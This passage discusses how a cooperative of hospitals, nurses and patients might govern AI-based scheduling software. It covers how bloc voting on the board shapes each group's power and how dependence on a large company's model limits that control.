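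A hospital scheduler would be harder to own collectively. The typographers in the UTOPIA project had their union's backing but still did not own the system they helped design. If 20 hospitals jointly funded a cooperative to build the software, and each hospital's manager cast its one vote, the hospitals would no longer depend on the vendor, but the nurses would have gained no say over the software.

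The cooperative could divide its board among several groups. Suppose nurses get four of the nine seats, hospitals three and patients two, and each group votes as a bloc. A decision needs five votes, so any two groups can pass it and no group can pass it alone. Patients then have as much power as nurses, although they have half as many seats. But if nurses had five seats and the other groups two each, the nurses could decide everything and the patients' votes would never matter. Patients' representatives should therefore look at how the other seats are divided as well as how many patients get.

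Such a board could set the weights, the rules for using nurses' data and the date of each update. But if it builds the scheduler on a large company's model, it cannot control that model or its price. Maas and Moreno Inglés cite analyses that treat massive computing power as the main source of AI companies' advantage, and 20 hospitals could not afford much of it. The hospitals could keep their data and test rosters in a form that works with other models, so they can switch if the supplier makes a change the board rejects.
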